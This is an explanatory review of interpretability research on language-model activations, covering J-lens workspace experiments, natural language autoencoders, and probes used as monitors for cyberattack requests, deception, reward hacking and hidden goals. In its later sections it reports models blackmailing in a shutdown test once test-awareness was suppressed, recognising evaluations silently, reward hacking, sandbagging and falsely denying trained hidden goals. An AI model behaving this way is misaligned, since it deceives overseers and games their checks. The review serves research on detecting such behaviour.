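The last row shows that when the rest of the vector did change the answer, it did so mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, the effect almost disappeared.

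The model apparently represents the spider first and computes its number of legs afterwards. Swapping the vectors for the intermediate concepts began to work about 17 per cent of the network's depth earlier than swapping the vectors for the answers. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the vector for "spider" already contains some of "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly.

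The vectors also work in different tasks. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. Across 16 such tasks, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They often failed when the original word had been only weakly active in the lens, and they worked poorly for numbers.

### Used but not reported

Tense is an example of information that a model uses without having it in a reportable form. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that called for a verb in the past tense. The word "past" never appeared among the top words in the lens when they asked the model to predict the next word, but it did appear as the model read the same passage when they asked when the events took place. The model predicted words in the right tense regardless, so it evidently used tense even when the lens showed no sign of it.

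In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens. The model answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in each task, so its presence there did not show whether the model would use it.

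The difference may depend on where the researchers made the swap as well as on format. They swapped activations only at the words of the question, not in the passage, so the model could still use the unaltered Spanish to continue the text. It could also have used the passage to answer questions about the language, but those answers followed the altered activations.

A third experiment made the swap at every position. The model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which depends on the number of characters in each line. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where the model broke lines, but when asked for the count, it answered 65 instead of 46. Because the swap covered every position, its location cannot explain this difference. However, the lens showed almost no numbers while the model was breaking lines, so there was little to swap. The best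 evidence that the model used a count held elsewhere is that it broke the lines correctly, which it could hardly do without one.

The researchers also removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The model could still classify sentiment and find answers in a text, but its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero when they removed the vectors over the widest range of layers. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, which suggests that written reasoning can do some of what the removed vectors do.

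### Knowing that a situation is a test

A model may also represent something it could report but doesn't mention. One safety test checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for such words and ran the test 180 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and the number of blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13.

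This suggests that recognising the test influenced what the model did. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda points out that there may be a simpler explanation. Removing the vector for "fake" may just make the model less likely to write the word, and the model may then behave differently because it has not written that the situation is fake, rather than because of silent recognition. Nanda still expects recognition to have some effect, and finds the experiments on reasoning more convincing because the intermediate concepts never appear in the text.

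### How far to trust the lens

Nanda and two colleagues reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 short texts to compute the lens. The review treats the lens as a rough approximation to the model's working memory. The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, so it is bound to miss some, and Nanda also expects it to show concepts that aren't there. These errors matter more in interventions, because removing a slightly wrong vector leaves part of the concept in place and disturbs something else.

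In a comment on the review, a reader describes testing for such false alarms by using the lens to detect whether a model had silently followed a hint. On control inputs with nothing to find, the lens stayed at chance. On real cases it scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counts the words in the transcript, a smaller lead than the margin the reader had set in advance.

The J-lens may not suit every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that it ranked the right word lower than the plain logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Using 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference, and Nanda's replication succeeded with fewer texts, so too little data is probably not the cause. GPT-2 is a much smaller and older model, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models have a comparable workspace.

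### Loudness and decodability

If the lens shows what a model is thinking about, it might also show where a probe would work. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, tested this idea. They chose a set of words V that express a topic, such as direction, and defined the topic's loudness at an activation a as the logarithm of the total probability the lens gives to those words:

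loudness(a) = log Σ lens(a)_v, summed over the words v in V.

Researchers had two language models move step by step through small mazes, reasoning in writing before each move. At many points, they interrupted the reasoning and forced the model to choose up, down, left or right. They then used a probe to predict this choice from the model's activation at that point. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

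The table gives the accuracy of linear probes trained on randomly chosen positions, so that the training data did not favour loud ones.

| Positions used for testing | GPT-OSS-20B (%) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Loudest in the J-lens | 75.1 | 43.2 |
| Loudest in the logit lens | 69.8 | 42.1 |
| Random | 65.5 | 34.7 |

Accuracy rose with loudness even after the researchers excluded words about direction and the two tokens on either side of each. The lens was less useful for choosing a layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the loudest layer was slightly worse than the best one, and choosing the middle layer would have worked about as well.

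The lens could not replace the probe, though. Of the four directions, the one it ranked highest matched the move only 26.6 per cent of the time in GPT-OSS-20B and 33.2 per cent in Qwen. A strong activation indicates that the model is representing direction, but the lens reveals little about which direction.

This complicates the idea that the lens displays whatever a model can report. The model could name a move when forced to, and a probe could predict that move well, but the word for it did not stand out in the lens. The model may have assembled its answer from activations at several earlier tokens, or formed it only after the interruption. It may also encode its next move in a form that does not match the vectors for single words. Dimofte and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results show only where information can be decoded.

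### Descriptions in ordinary language

A list of single words leaves a lot out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to describe activations in whole sentences. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the average of

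‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

as small as possible.

Nothing in this formula makes the text readable, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another model. This was enough to account for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this figure to 60 to 80 per cent. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced it only slightly, so the two parts were probably not communicating in a hidden code.

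A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that the model uses this information. The training objective favours whatever makes activations differ most, whether or not it affects the output. An explanation that accounts for 80 per cent of the variance leaves out 20 per cent. The whole J-space accounted for less than that in the experiments of Gurnee and colleagues, so the explanation could in principle omit everything the model was reasoning with.

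The verbaliser also invents details. For example, it may describe a text about a Korean dynasty as mentioning a particular king when the text doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. The verbaliser is itself a large language model, so it could also infer things that the original model had not. Its description, like a probe's prediction, is therefore not a report by the original model.

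The descriptions can nevertheless reveal information that the model does not state in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 sets of test questions for descriptions suggesting that it recognised a test. They found such descriptions in more than 5 per cent of transcripts for ten of the sets, and in seven of those ten sets the model never mentioned being tested. Such descriptions also appeared in 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions. Rewriting the questions to be more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected if the descriptions track what the model represents.

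Evidence about use came from editing the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and made matching changes elsewhere, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the activation with the one for the edited text had no effect in this model. In an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, replacement worked consistently at the layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

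The edit introduced the word "mouse", so it may just have made the model more likely to say that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without adding any word for an odd number, and the model gave odd numbers more often than after random changes. The description evidently captured something that influenced the choice, at least in this setting. However, the model's preference for even numbers changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

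## When prediction is enough: probes as monitors

A company that runs a language model may only want a warning when a user asks for help with a cyberattack, or when the model cheats on a task. A probe can provide one with little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. The warning only has to be accurate, so it doesn't seem to matter whether the model uses the information that the probe reads.

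*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that merely correlated activations may be acceptable if the correlation also holds in the data on which the probe will be tested. This condition is hard to guarantee because users of a deployed model will write things that nobody included in the training data.

### Why an idle correlate may fail

A monitor for the two-unit network y = 3h₁, where each unit is 0 or 1, might need to warn whenever the output is 3. In the training data, h₂ equals h₁ 95 per cent of the time, so a probe that reads only h₂ is right 95 per cent of the time. If the two units are unrelated in deployment and each value is equally common, the same probe is right half the time. A probe that reads h₁ is right on any data, because h₁ determines the output.

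There is no such guarantee in real networks, because many things affect their outputs at once. Still, we have a reason to expect a feature to keep predicting a behaviour when the inputs change if it drives that behaviour, but not if it is merely correlated with it.

The reasoning is weaker when the monitor has to classify the user's request. Whether someone is asking for help with a cyberattack doesn't depend on what the model does with the request, so information about the request that the model encodes but doesn't use would work well. The danger is that the monitor relies instead on correlates, such as a suspicious word, and a model may use those too.

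### Monitoring what users ask

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to detect conversations in which a model's response could lead to significant harm, for example because it gives medical advice. The researchers trained the probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets. The mean AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a random high-stakes conversation scores higher than a random low-stakes one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

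The best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model used as a monitor caught 55 per cent, when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of low-stakes ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 999 false ones in every 100,000 conversations. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a language model, which can take around a million times as much computation.

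The probe classified a harmless question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". They had already filtered out training examples whose labels could be guessed from individual words, but the filter evidently missed some cues. Adding as few as 32 examples from the new setting to the training data improved the probes. GPT-4o also labelled the test data. People who checked samples largely agreed with its labels, but the scores strictly measure how well the probes predict GPT-4o's judgement, and they are not evidence that Llama "knows" the stakes.

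*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The table compares three probes, none trained on long prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompts itself. All the test data differed from the training data.

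| Error (%) | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

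The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, which could explain its failure on long prompts even if it does not rely on a correlate. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 0.1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, just above a threshold of 0, but falls to −0.99 in a prompt of 100,000. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which is 10 in both cases. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It missed only 1.3 per cent of long attacks when the researchers trained it on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

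Sending about 8 per cent of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Like the high-stakes probes, these monitors classify the user's text. The results support a claim about prediction, and the researchers don't claim that Gemini knows it is assisting an attack.

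### Monitoring for deception

Deception is harder to probe for because the label describes the model's own behavior. The best-known attempt is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill's team inserted simple factual statements as the model's answers, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They then trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received.

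On new tests, in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96. However, it sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and later research found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model than the original Llama 3.3 70B, and tested it on ten datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset, in which models are pressured to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly, it was 0.374, so the probe tended to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones. Probes trained on part of each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Within those nine datasets, the activations therefore separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly, though perhaps partly through correlates of deception specific to each dataset.

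When the researchers varied how they trained 2,000 probes, the wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. Using the best wording for each dataset raised the mean AUROC to 0.797, but the researchers chose that wording after seeing the test results. They recommend separate probes for the kinds of deception that matter most to an organisation.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) investigated why a probe fails on new data. They trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations during deceptive role-play, and its AUROC on three other datasets was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. They then kept only the 100 directions in which the activations varied most on the role-play data. Probes trained on the new datasets using only these directions reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95, so the directions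 contained the information needed to detect deception in those datasets.

Using only a small selection of the directions, usually 8 to 15, raised the two lowest scores by more than 0.2, even though the probe still learned its weights from role-play alone. Yoo and Skapars needed labelled examples from the new datasets to choose these directions. Keeping the directions the role-play probe had weighted most heavily didn't improve the scores, so a direction's weight in training was a poor guide to how well it would predict elsewhere. The researchers didn't intervene on the model, so nobody knows whether it uses the directions that transferred.

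### Do used features hold up better?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly on five tasks, one of which asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. To find variables that the model uses, they ran DAS, which searches for directions whose values can be swapped to change the output. They then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the answers, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

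The table averages their AUROC results for linear probes over the five tasks and over ten changes to the inputs, two per task.

| What the probe read | Original inputs | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Variables the model uses | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| The prompt's last token, chosen without testing for use | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| The activation without the used variables | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Probes on used variables gave the best predictions on changed inputs, but this alone doesn't show that they are less affected by the changes. They were already far better than probes on the rest of the activation on the original inputs, and their scores fell more when the inputs changed (0.12 against 0.05). The comparison with the last-token probe is fairer because the two probes did equally well on the original inputs in the price task and a task about recalling facts. The probe on used variables then did better on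 all four changed versions, averaging 0.85 against 0.78.

Huang and colleagues got their best predictions for eight of the ten changes by intervening instead of probing. They took a variable that the model uses, copied its value from the new input into several inputs that the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the outputs changed as they should. However, this requires running the model several times for each new input.

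However, a feature that the model uses is only useful to a monitor if it differs between good and bad behaviour. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

These results concern correct answers on tasks whose workings researchers at least partly understand. Kramár et al., McKenzie et al. and Natarajan et al. didn't compare features the network uses with features it doesn't use, so there is no direct evidence yet that probes on used features are more reliable for detecting misuse and deception.

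### Predicting cheating and knowing about it

The interpretability company Goodfire makes the stronger claim in the title of *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which studies models that find shortcuts to a good score without doing the task as intended, for instance by copying a remembered solution. The researchers found this behaviour in 50 to 96 per cent of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. False alarms matter much less when cheating is this common. If half of all runs involved cheating, and a probe caught 43 per cent of those runs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, about 98 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

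Goodfire found a direction that accompanies reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. As predictors, the resulting probes detect reward hacking "quite effectively", work well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read the written reasoning, according to the summary of the findings.

To show that the direction isn't a spurious correlate, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activate it most. One describes computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another describes a program that cheated by hiding information in images. These examples make it unlikely that the direction only detects a style of code. But the model wasn't cheating when it was processing these texts. The direction seems to encode the idea of cheating, and a model could represent that idea without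 recognising that its own behaviour is cheating. The article's text puts "know" in quotation marks, which fits this evidence better than the title does.

When a probe is meant to detect what a model knows or intends, even the labels are uncertain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares some deceptive behaviour to that of a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, not because it wants its owner to believe anything. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may likewise be following a trained reflex. A model told to deceive may be playing a role, and pressure in a prompt may change what a model believes, making its new answer honest. In all these cases, a probe can predict which responses are labelled deceptive without detecting an intention to deceive.

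Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoided the question of intent by looking for statements that a model believes to be false. They trained probes on up to 153,000 conversations from 28 sources, mostly with falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a second task. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the probes' best AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. The researchers set the thresholds on the test data, so false alarms could be more common in practice.

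The probes kept improving as the training data grew, with no sign of levelling off. Every sample included all 28 sources, so this shows that a larger dataset helps, but not whether a more varied one would.

Their experiments with hidden goals come closer to testing what information a model has. They compared two specially trained models that both deny having the same goal, though only one has it. With the written reasoning removed, a monitor that reads the text cannot tell the denials apart, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Another model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional company and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94 per cent of these false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. When the prompt described the user as a non-paying customer, for whom the model had learned to behave normally, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the same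 denials, so it was not just recognising a topic from the model's training.

The results were less consistent across all eight models with hidden goals. The AUROC was above 0.9 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. The probe's median was 0.908. A simpler method, which asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities it gives to admitting and denying a lie, had a median of 0.913. So the model's word scores often contain information about the lie too. Hollinsworth and colleagues have good evidence that activations can distinguish a true denial from a false one, but they didn't alter the activations to test whether that information influences what the model says.
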